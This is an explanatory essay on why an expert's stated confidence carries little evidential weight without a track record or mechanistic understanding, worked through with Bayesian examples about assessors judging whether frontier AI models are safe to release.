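# Why expert confidence loses evidential weight without a track record or mechanistic understanding

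## Why does an expert's word count as evidence at all?

Expert testimony is a statement by a person with special knowledge to listeners who cannot easily check it. Patients, jurors and regulators depend on it. Philosophers ask when this dependence is reasonable, and psychologists and meteorologists have developed ways to measure how often expert judgments come true. When companies and governments ask experts whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe enough to release, someone has to decide how much weight to give the experts' confidence in their answers.

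Two people may each say "I am 95% confident" and deserve very different amounts of belief. Suppose one is a weather forecaster who expects sun tomorrow, and the other is an *assessor* who says that a new AI model cannot plan and carry out a cyberattack without human help. An assessor is a person, inside or outside the company that built an AI system, who judges whether the system is dangerous or safe enough. A virologist whom a company hires to find out if its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen is also an assessor.

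Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecaster to explain what 95% confidence can mean. Suppose it was sunny on 95% of the days for which the forecaster predicted sun. If past performance is a guide to future performance, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the next such prediction. The figure then describes the forecasting process, and anyone with the records can compute it. An assessor who gives a figure of 95% for a new AI model usually has no such record of earlier predictions. A listener cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from a careful weighing of evidence or from a hunch.

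Weather forecasters have very large track records. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service and two private companies issued over two years. Such checks also show where a forecaster's figures are unreliable. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, examined 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations. Near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% matched how often it rained well, but those above 90% did not. So a "95%" from The Weather Channel in those years needed a correction, and nobody could have known this without the record.

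A record also has to cover the right *reference class*, the group of past cases that a listener treats as similar enough to the present one for the record to count. Forecasts of tomorrow's rain and forecasts of rain a week ahead, for example, belong to different reference classes. In a conference version of the rain-forecast comparison, Bickel and colleagues note that The Weather Channel did relatively well when forecasting less than three days ahead and worse beyond that. For the AI assessor, the natural reference class is earlier AI models, but it is very unclear whether they are similar enough.

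### What a listener can go by

Hume gave the classic account of trust in testimony in the eighteenth century. In *Of Miracles*, he held that people believe witnesses because they have observed the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", not because they can see in advance any connection between testimony and truth. The strength of their belief should therefore follow what they have observed. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance. Hume adds that testimony is weaker when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too hard, with "too violent asseverations". On this account, a confident manner adds nothing by itself and can count against the speaker.

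One of Hume's examples bears on new technology. An Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first reports of it. He was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly", because the reports described a state of nature outside all his experience and so required very strong testimony. AI's unfamiliarity is likewise a reason to ask for stronger evidence, both from those who report a danger and from those who report that there is none. The prince's mistake also shows that something can be real even if nobody nearby has seen it.

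Some philosophers think Hume asks too much, because nobody has personally checked enough statements to justify a general trust in other people. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that an assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Alvin Goldman questions whether we need to assume this default trust. In *Experts* (2001), he suggests that small children, who hear mostly about things they can see for themselves, such as cats and toys, might learn from experience that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. The dispute matters less here than it seems to, because any default trust disappears when the hearer learns that the speaker couldn't know, as when a man describing passing cars turns out to be wearing a blindfold. Default trust in everybody also doesn't help a hearer decide which of two experts to believe when they contradict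 each other.

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use in that situation: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by experts on expertise (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging an expert's arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot find out whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one side of a debate answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. This is some sign that the first side has more expertise, but a delicate one, as Goldman admits, since a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly.

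Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assessor paid by the company whose model is under review has the same kind of interest. But knowing about interests mostly helps a listener decide whom to trust less, because a person with nothing to gain may still know nothing about the subject.

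Agreement among experts is often weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, even if the guru is reliable. The same can be true of less slavish followers, because another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Ten AI assessors who have all read the same test report and deferred to its conclusion therefore provide little more evidence than one.

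Credentials are a form of agreement. Established members of a field certify a newcomer who has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so a degree is only as reliable as the certifiers' judgment. A field can have many certificates and little proven skill. Goldman cites a 1994 book in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes made this charge against the mental health professions. Tracing the certificates back to the certifiers' own teachers raises the same problem, so the chain must eventually reach someone whose judgments have some other support.

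For Goldman that support is the track record, a set of past judgments that somebody later checked, and he thinks it may be the best of the five. Laypeople can check an expert without sharing the expert's knowledge, he argues, because some statements that only an expert can judge now can be checked by anyone later. Only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but on that date anyone there can look up and see. A listener who sees such predictions come true repeatedly can infer that the predictor knows something, and can extend some trust to the people the predictor trains. Goldman concedes that the opportunity to check is rare, since a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

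The other possible support for an expert's word is understanding. The forum post *Evaluating expertise* contrasts a "black box" view of an expert, which looks only at past accuracy, with a "clear box" view, which examines how the expert reaches judgments and can be used when no record exists yet. Ideally, this examination reveals *mechanistic understanding*, meaning knowledge of a system's parts and their interactions good enough to predict behavior in untested conditions. An engineer who knows how load passes through each member of a bridge can predict what will happen under a weight the bridge has never carried. Understanding can also make agreement between experts stronger evidence. On Goldman's account, a colleague's agreement counts when the colleague has thought of and answered objections that the original expert missed, which takes some grasp of the subject.

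Familiarity with a debate is easy to mistake for either kind of support. Goldman distinguishes people who have the right answers to a field's main questions from people who thoroughly know the existing evidence and everyone's views on it, and allows that both may be called experts. An AI assessor who has read every published evaluation can be an expert in the second, weaker sense even if nobody knows whether their verdicts come true.

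### Why calibration is not enough

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who says "80%" on many occasions. The person is well calibrated if 80% of those statements come true, and overconfident if only 70% do. A single outcome shows very little, because claims made at 70% should sometimes fail.

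A perfectly calibrated assessor can still be useless for deciding which AI models to release. Suppose five of the 100 models under review are dangerous. Assessor A knows this proportion and nothing else, and says "95% likely to be safe" about every model. A is perfectly calibrated, because 95 of the 100 models are safe. But a company that releases every model A rates above 90% will release all five dangerous ones. The *false-assurance rate*, the share of dangerous systems that receive the verdict "safe", is 100%.

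Assessor A lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give different answers for dangerous and harmless cases. A smoke alarm discriminates if it sounds for a fire but not for burnt toast. Assessor B discriminates better than A. B gives 90 models a 100% chance of being harmless, and all 90 are. B gives the remaining ten, which include the five dangerous ones, a 50% chance. B is also perfectly calibrated, and the company now knows which ten models to investigate.

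The Brier score, a standard measure of probability judgments, captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "dangerous", so lower is better. Lichtenstein and colleagues give a breakdown of it by the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

B = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here N is the number of judgments and c is the share of all cases that turn out safe. The sums run over groups of judgments with the same stated probability. Group t has nₜ members, a stated probability rₜ and an observed share of safe cases cₜ. The first term, c(1 − c), reflects how uncertain the cases are to begin with. The term with (rₜ − cₜ)² penalizes bad calibration. The formula subtracts the final term, called resolution, which rewards a forecaster for sorting cases into groups with different outcomes. A and B face the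 same starting uncertainty, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and neither has a calibration penalty. A has only one group, so A's resolution is zero and the score stays at 0.0475. B's resolution is 0.0225, which lowers the score to 0.025.

Calibration is easier to repair than resolution. If an expert's "90%" comes true 70% of the time, a listener who has the record can read it as 70%. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction cannot supply missing resolution. A weather forecaster, for example, can always predict the long-run average for the season, but such a forecast, according to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, "does not discriminate at all between events and non-events". The group also gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but rarely useful. An assessor who has judged every AI model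 so far incapable of catastrophe may have a similarly accurate but uninformative record.

### Where expert judgment enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a nuclear operator might argue in writing that its reactor will stay cool through a power failure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The safety case it sketches has a scope, an objective, arguments and evidence. The sample objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

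Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rest on an *inability claim*, which says that a system lacks the capability to cause a given harm, such as "this model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent". A developer can also offer a *conservative bound*, a deliberately cautious limit such as "the chance that this model enables a major cyberattack this year is at most one in a thousand". Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, since a claim that there is no risk is stronger, but a claim that the risk is at most some figure may be easier to support.

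Expert judgment is needed before anyone runs a test, to decide which threats to consider and how much capability is too much. The sample case of Buhl and colleagues includes the results of an expert consultation on these "red lines", along with the experts' names and the method, a procedure they call expert elicitation. (In AI testing, "elicitation" also means trying to bring out a model's full capability.) Judgment is needed again to interpret the results. In a *rule-out evaluation*, a developer takes a model's failure on a test to show that it lacks a dangerous capability, but somebody must decide whether the model could not do the task or the testers did not get the best out of it. Buhl and colleagues report significant disagreement about how valid such evaluations are.

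Expert judgment can also fill gaps that no test can. The sample case allows for a year of improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and nobody can test next year's software, so somebody has to estimate its effect. Companies have also used staff judgment when tests could not settle a question, such as whether a model can automate AI research. Buhl and colleagues list expert judgments as a possible type of evidence, alongside empirical tests, mathematical models, formal proofs and documents about company procedures. They also state that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their systems, so the experts in the sample case lack one of the two things that could support their word.

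Barrett and colleagues later tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven of its components had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers can reach such levels, especially for judgments about future events. To make the estimates more transparent, they replaced the human panel with language models in a version of the Delphi method, which collects and combines several experts' estimates. Another team can rerun such a panel, which is an advantage over a meeting of specialists. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, so the panel's estimates need checking against outcomes, just as a forecaster's do.

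By 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute had published templates for them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testing at release found nothing bad. Aircraft engineers also test, but their case for an engine rests on design decisions, made throughout development, that reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to start equally early, by identifying hazards. That would give experts more to judge, including choices about training and architecture, well before the model is finished.

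## How far should a confident statement move us when we do not know how reliable the expert is?

Suppose a company believes that its new AI model has a 20% chance of being too dangerous to release. It asks an expert, who examines the model and says "safe". How far this should lower the company's estimate of the risk depends on how often the expert says "safe" about safe systems and how often about dangerous ones. The company can find the new estimate with a short calculation if it knows both rates. It can still calculate an estimate if it is unsure of them, but the expert's statement is then much weaker evidence.

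### What a verdict does to the risk

Suppose that of 1,000 models like this one, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. If the expert says "safe" about 95% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones, that makes 760 safe models and 10 dangerous ones. A model the expert calls safe therefore has a 10 in 770 chance, or 1.3%, of being dangerous.

Odds make the same calculation shorter. An 80% chance of safety means odds of 4 to 1, since the model is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, and in terms of odds it is:

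odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence should move us. Here it is the rate at which the expert says "safe" about safe systems, divided by the false-assurance rate. That gives 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the odds that the system is safe from 4:1 to 76:1. The chance that it is unsafe is then 1 in 77, which is again 1.3%.

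An expert who rarely clears dangerous systems can provide strong evidence of safety even if they fail to recognize many safe ones. An expert who clears half of all safe systems but just 1% of dangerous ones has a likelihood ratio of 50, while one who clears every safe system and a quarter of the dangerous ones has a ratio of 4. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann measure a source's reliability as one minus the ratio of its false-positive rate to its true-positive rate. They point out that if a source never gives a false positive, a listener can fully believe its positive reports, however many true cases it misses.

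When an expert gives a probability, such as "95% safe", the listener should treat the number as data, like the result of an experiment, rather than adopt 5% as the risk. Valsecchi explains this approach in *Learning from Experts* (2008). It comes from Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), which set out the first theory of expert advice that was fully consistent with Bayesian probability. The listener estimates how likely this expert would be to say "95%" if the system were safe, then divides that by how likely the expert would be to say it if the system were dangerous. The result is the likelihood ratio. If the expert would say "95%" just as readily in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the figure should not change the listener's view.

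### What changes when the expert may know nothing

A listener rarely knows an expert's error rates, least of all for a new kind of system. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is informed, with the error rates above, and a 50% chance that the expert is uninformed. An uninformed expert says "safe" 90% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or not. The company now has to average each rate over the two possibilities:

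(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.925 / 0.475 ≈ 1.95

The likelihood ratio has dropped from 19 to about 1.95. The odds of safety rise only to about 7.8 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 11%. A trusted expert would have reduced the risk to 1.3%.

Noor and Yang (2026) study this kind of doubt in general in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They show that the listener's final belief is a weighted average of the belief that would be right if the source works as described and the belief that would be right if it doesn't. In the example, the risk is 1.3% if the expert is informed and still 20% if the expert is uninformed. The weights are 46% and 54%, because an uninformed expert is slightly more likely to have said "safe". The informed case contributes 0.6 percentage points of risk and the uninformed case contributes 10.8. Nearly all the remaining risk therefore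 comes from the chance that the expert knows nothing, so making an informed expert more accurate would not reduce it much.

This puts a ceiling on the force of the statement. Let r be the probability that the expert is informed, and b the rate at which an uninformed expert says "safe". Even if an informed expert never makes a mistake, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed

1 + r / ((1 − r) × b)

With r = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the ceiling is about 2.1, which leaves a risk of 10.6%. Suppose the expert claims to be right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%. If the company knew that both figures were accurate, the change would cut the remaining risk from 1.3% to 0.025%, about a fiftieth of what it was. With a 50% chance that the expert is uninformed, it cuts the risk from 11.4% to 10.6%.

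The table repeats the calculation for different degrees of trust. The middle columns are for an informed expert who is right 95% of the time, and the last two are for one who is always right.

| Chance that the expert is informed | Likelihood ratio | Remaining risk | Highest possible ratio | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 16.7% | 1.28 | 16.4% |
| 50% | 1.95 | 11.4% | 2.11 | 10.6% |
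| 80% | 4.27 | 5.5% | 5.44 | 4.4% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 3.4% | 11 | 2.2% |
| 99% | 16.2 | 1.5% | 111 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 19 | 1.3% | no limit | 0% |

Raising the chance that the expert is informed from 50% to 90% does far more for the company than making an informed expert perfect.

The ceiling also depends on what uninformed experts tend to say. If they said "safe" only 10% of the time, because they usually assumed the worst, the likelihood ratio in the example would be 7 instead of 1.95. For the same reason, a warning from the original expert carries more weight than a reassurance. An informed expert calls about 95% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones "dangerous", while an uninformed expert says it 10% of the time in both cases. If the expert is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, the likelihood ratio in favor of danger is 0.525 / 0.075 = 7, and a warning should raise the company's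 estimate of the risk from 20% to 64%.

An expert may also be well informed and have a reason to mislead. One of Noor and Yang's examples is a sender who wants the receiver to believe something and therefore reports it whatever the truth is. An assessor like this who wants the model released would always say "safe". If there is a 50% chance that the assessor is like this, the ceiling is exactly 2. A company may have several such worries at once, such as a 25% chance that the expert always says "safe" out of loyalty and a 25% chance that the expert says it 80% of the time out of habit. Noor and Yang show that the listener can combine such suspicions into one weighted average, which here gives the uninformed expert's 90%.

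Conflicts of interest can also make fine differences in stated confidence uninformative. Valsecchi describes a 1982 result by the economists Crawford and Sobel, in which an expert knows the truth perfectly but wants a different decision than the listener would. The expert's messages can then convey at most which of a limited number of broad bands contains the truth, so "95%" and "99.9%" may fall into the same band. Valsecchi's survey also covers a model by Bayarri and DeGroot in which experts gain or lose influence according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Experts with almost no influence do best by claiming certainty, while those with nearly all of it never make extreme forecasts. Very high confidence from an unknown expert may therefore be an attempt to gain influence.

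### A statement is also evidence about the speaker

The company has used its opinion of the expert to decide how far to believe the statement, but it can also use the statement to revise that opinion. Bovens and Hartmann built a simple model of this for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and later applied it to witnesses. In the model, a witness is either perfectly reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, who reports that the claim is true with a fixed probability whether or not it is true.

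Let h be the listener's prior probability for the claim, r the prior probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that a randomizer asserts the claim. After the witness asserts it, the new probabilities are:

P(claim is true) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

P(witness is reliable) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

The denominator of both formulas is the total probability of the report, which is the sum of two terms. A reliable witness makes the report only if the claim is true, and the probability that the witness is reliable and the claim is true is hr. A randomizer makes the report with probability a whether or not the claim is true, which adds a(1 − r).

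Suppose an assessor says that a new model cannot write working malware, although the company's previous model could. Before hearing this, the listener thought the claim only 10% likely to be true and gave the assessor a 50% chance of being reliable. If randomizers say such reassuring things 90% of the time, the probability that the assessor is reliable falls from 50% to 10%, while the probability that the claim is true rises from 10% to 19%. Hume's Indian prince could have responded to the first reports of frost in the same way, by losing confidence in the travelers while thinking frost slightly more likely.

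The exact figures depend on *a*, the probability that a randomizer makes the claim. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) follows Bovens and Hartmann in setting *a* at 50% by default. With that value, the assessor's reliability falls to 17% and the probability of the claim rises to 25%. In general, the witness gains trust only if *h*, the claim's prior probability, is greater than *a*. In the company's case, "safe" had a prior probability of 80% and uninformed experts say it 90% of the time, so the verdict slightly lowers trust in the expert.

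Trust can also fall because an informed expert would rarely have made the statement. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. A genuine request is so improbable that the receiver suspects a scam. Similarly, a very strict expert, if informed, might call only 9.5% of safe systems and 0.5% of dangerous ones "safe". For a listener with complete trust, the likelihood ratio is still 19. But if there is a 50% chance that the expert is uninformed and calls 90% of all systems "safe", the ratio is only 1.1, because anyone who says "safe" is probably uninformed.

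People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read short claims, such as that drinking plenty of fluids, or in another version taking valium, is a good remedy for a severe cough. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Participants' opinion of the source depended on how expected the claim was, and their opinion of the claim depended on how reliable the source seemed.

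This way of judging experts risks leading listeners to trust whoever agrees with them. Suppose two people each think a witness is 50% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable witness would say "safe" at random half the time. Before hearing the witness, one thinks the model is 90% likely to be safe and the other thinks 10%. After hearing "safe", the optimist puts the witness's reliability at 64% and the pessimist at 17%. Both have reasoned correctly, but neither has learned how often the witness is right. Noor and Yang show that this process produces a form of confirmation bias even in a listener who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Merdes and colleagues contrast this method with using a track record, without which a listener can only compare the source's statements with uncertain beliefs. They argue that the formal models they examine do not solve the basic problem of establishing reliability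 from that starting point.

One of those models, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for any degree of reliability, including sources that are wrong more often than right. If a listener expects a source to be right only 30% of the time, hearing it say "safe" lowers an 80% probability of safety to 63%. Collins and colleagues mention a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes a customer prefer the other. Merdes and colleagues are uneasy that, in Olsson's model, the listener's starting assumptions can decide whether the same report counts for or against a claim. For AI assessors, it seems safer to assume that an unreliable expert is merely uninformative, unless there is a specific reason to think the expert is wrong more often than right.

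### Repetition and second opinions

If one expert's statement lowers the risk so little, the company could ask for a second. Suppose the original expert examines the model again, with any errors independent of those in the first examination, and again says "safe". The risk falls from 11.4% to 10.6%. If a different expert who is equally likely to be informed says "safe" after a separate examination instead, the risk falls to 6.2%. The second expert's verdict lowers the risk more because that expert may be informed even if the original one is not, whereas the doubt about the original expert applies to both of that expert's verdicts.

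Bovens and Hartmann found that hearing a claim again from the same witness is sometimes better evidence than hearing it from a new one. Repetition makes the listener more confident that the witness is not a randomizer, someone whose answers don't depend on the truth. This gain outweighs the benefit of independence if (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half, where a is the probability that a randomizer makes the claim and r is the probability that the witness is reliable. The witness must therefore be probably unreliable, and randomizers must seldom make the claim. In AI safety, uninformed experts tend to say "safe" too often, so asking a new expert is usually better.

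Asking the same expert again provides even a small gain only if the expert does a second examination rather than repeating the earlier verdict. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) analyzes how a language model should update on reports that may have been repeated many times. Only distinct original pieces of evidence count, and several pieces from one source are not independent if the source's reliability is uncertain. A safety verdict that appears in a test report, a press release and a board presentation is still one verdict. Valsecchi mentions an extreme case, the "ultimate yes-man", who repeats the listener's own opinion. A company that tells its assessor what it hopes to hear can become more confident from hearing its own opinion repeated, without gaining any new evidence.

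A second favorable report from the same expert can lower the probability that a model is safe. Suppose two favorable test results are possible, each with a 20% chance of occurring if the model is safe and a 10% chance if it is dangerous. The expert has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable expert reports each result 90% of the time, whether or not it occurred. The first favorable report raises the probability of safety from 80% to 81.5%, but the second lowers it to 80.6%, because a reliable expert would rarely have both results to report, while an unreliable one would usually report both. Bovens and Hartmann identified this effect and found it most widespread when the source is probably unreliable, unreliable sources tend to report positive results, and the results are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true.

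Agreement on something strange can be more convincing than agreement on something expected. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003). When several independent witnesses agree, a listener can end up more confident in a report that seemed less plausible at first than in one that seemed more plausible. If five assessors who have never spoken to each other all describe the same obscure flaw in a model, guessing is a poor explanation, because people who were guessing would have described different flaws. Guessing explains their agreement much better if all five say "safe".

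### Should the listener simply adopt the expert's probability?

One objection is that the listener should not adjust the expert's figure at all, because the expert has seen more evidence and knows better what it means. If a well-informed expert says there is a 95% chance the model is safe, a less informed company might do best to adopt that figure.

Philosophers call this deference, and in some cases it is clearly right. For example, under one principle that Gallow discusses, someone who knows that the objective chance of an event is 30% should be 30% confident that it will happen. A human advisor may lack evidence that the listener has, so Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that a listener who completely defers should believe what the advisor would believe if given that evidence. If the company knows that some of the test computers failed during the expert's evaluation,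 for instance, it should ask what the expert would say after hearing about the failure.

Even a listener who fully trusts the expert needs to know what information the expert's probability is based on. Morris's *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) proves that, under certain conditions, the listener should multiply a calibrated expert's probability by the listener's own and then rescale the result. With the company's 80% and the expert's 95%, this gives 98.7%, leaving the familiar risk of 1.3%. But if the expert had already taken the company's reasons into account, multiplying would count them twice, and the right answer would be the expert's 95%, with a risk of 5%.

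Neither of these figures allows for the possibility that the expert is uninformed. Suppose the expert's 95% does take the company's reasons into account, and that informed and uninformed experts are equally likely to say "95%". If the company thinks the expert is as likely to be informed as uninformed, its estimate should be 87.5%, halfway between the expert's 95% and its own 80%. By this calculation, the company should adopt the expert's 95% only if there is no chance that the expert is uninformed.

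A weaker form of deference, called "total trust", does not require the listener to copy the expert's number. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) states it formally, drawing on work by Dorst and colleagues. Roughly, if the listener learns only that the expert's estimate is above some level, the listener's own estimate should end up above that level too. According to the forum post *local trust*, a listener with this trust would rather make decisions using the expert's probabilities than their own, and expects the expert to be at least as accurate by any reasonable measure. The company does not yet have total trust in its expert, since hearing "95%" leaves its own estimate at only 87.5%.

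Deference is also difficult when there are two experts. Suppose the company would adopt Ana's figure if it heard only from Ana, adopt Ben's if it heard only from Ben, and take an average if it heard from both and they disagreed. Gallow shows in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that these policies cannot all fit the laws of probability. If Ana says 90%, the company must be 90% confident before it hears from Ben. The average it expects to reach after hearing from Ben must also be 90%, so it must expect Ben's figure to be 90% on average. The same reasoning applies if it hears from Ben first, and both requirements can hold for every figure only if the company is certain that Ana and Ben will never disagree. A company that thinks they might disagree therefore has to model their reliability.

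### Where does the prior on reliability come from?

The 50% chance that the expert is informed was an arbitrary assumption, and a different one would have given a different risk. In the table, the remaining risk is 16.7% if the chance is 20% and 5.5% if it is 80%. Bayes' rule requires consistency but does not determine which chance is correct. Someone who takes the expert's stated error rates at face value is also assuming that the chance is 100%, which usually has less support than 50%.

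Often the company doesn't need to know exactly how likely the expert is to be informed, because it can calculate how high that probability must be to justify release. Suppose it will release the model only if the risk is below 1%. Even if an informed expert never errs, the company would have to be almost 96% sure that this expert is informed. It may not know whether the right figure is 30% or 70%, but neither is enough. Very strict targets require an unrealistic degree of trust. To meet the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case on this expert's word alone, the company would have to put the chance that the expert is uninformed below about one in two million.

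Some theorists would go further and use a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, for something so poorly understood. Valsecchi describes an approach by Epstein and Schneider in which a person holds a set of prior probabilities and a set of likelihoods, and discards the combinations that explain the observations badly. If the company can only put the chance that the expert is informed between 20% and 80%, it should report a remaining risk between 5.5% and 16.7%. Reporting a single figure of 11.4% would overstate what the company knows.

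For a single verdict and a single decision, a Bayesian can average over the range, but the average depends on weights that are as uncertain as the original figure. A cautious company can instead use the worst case, as engineers do when they choose a worst-case prior for a failure rate. If the company cannot rule out a zero probability that the expert is informed, the worst case is a likelihood ratio of 1, and the risk stays at 20% however confident the expert sounds.

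Offering experts a contract with payments that depend on what later happens may not help the company find out which of them are informed. Valsecchi reports that Olszewski and Sandroni considered experts who either know the relevant probabilities almost perfectly or know nothing, and assumed that people facing unknown probabilities judge a prospect by its worst case. Under these assumptions, no contract attracts the informed experts and keeps the uninformed ones away.

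## Do experience and a feeling of confidence make an expert accurate?

A company that has no record of an expert's past verdicts will probably judge the expert by years of experience and apparent confidence. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether either correlates with accuracy, mostly among professionals who make checkable predictions, such as psychiatrists who predict whether a patient will become violent. Many of the studies compare clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the facts. Such a rule might add a point for each previous assault and subtract one if the patient is over 40.

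### Professionals against simple rules

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 comparisons of professionals' predictions with those of statistical rules. The professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, had predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the professionals sometimes matched the rules but were never more accurate, though this result depends on a rescoring of one study.

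By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were nearly 100 comparisons of professionals' judgment with actuarial rules. The rules had equaled or beaten the professionals in virtually all of them, by margins ranging from small to large.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behavior and found the rules about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the rules were more accurate in 63 of the 136 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8 (6%), and the other 65 showed no difference. Ægisdóttir and colleagues analyzed 67 studies in 2006. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the rules had an advantage of 13% overall and 17% in predicting violent or criminal behavior.

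Professionals tied with the rules in nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues analyzed, and the average gap was modest. Many of the outcomes were hard to predict by any method, so the rules were often wrong too. But the professionals were very rarely more accurate than a short formula, even though they had years of training and often knew more about each case.

Some recent studies replace the formula with a program that learns from data. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists treated people who injured themselves without suicidal intent and predicted which of them would stop. The therapists were right 63% of the time and the program 67%, too small a difference to show that either was better. Both did better than predicting that every patient would stop, which would have been right 49% of the time.

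Other comparisons with AI measure how often a chatbot agrees with experts, without testing whether the experts are right. *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* includes a study in which ChatGPT-4 and anesthesiologists gave the same risk rating to 90% of about 2,850 surgical patients, but they could both be wrong when they agree.

### Why the rules win

People are less consistent than rules, and often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the formula that best predicted the clinician's answers from the 11 test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own way of weighing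 the scores, so Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied it inconsistently.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that separates consistency from the other ingredients of accuracy:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Rₑ measures how well the best weighting of the known facts predicts the outcome. Rₛ measures how consistently the expert applies some weighting of those facts, and G measures how closely that weighting matches the best one. C represents any knowledge that a simple weighting leaves out.

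Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.9, Rₛ is 0.7 and C is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that applies the expert's weights consistently has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and one with the best weights reaches 0.6. Most of the improvement in this example comes from consistency. If the known facts barely predict the outcome, Rₑ and the whole first term are close to zero, however experienced the expert is.

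Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies and found that formulas of this kind were more accurate than the people they imitated, with no clear evidence that the advantage depended on whether those people were experts or novices. There were exceptions, including a study in which ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests more accurately than the formulas did.

People also give facts the wrong weights. Most people who hear that a student could read fluently at age four predict equally impressive university grades, although early reading is only a weak guide to grades. In another of Kahneman and Klein's examples, baseball scouts paid too much attention to how a player looked. A statistical analysis can estimate how much each fact has mattered in past cases and detect weak signals that people miss.

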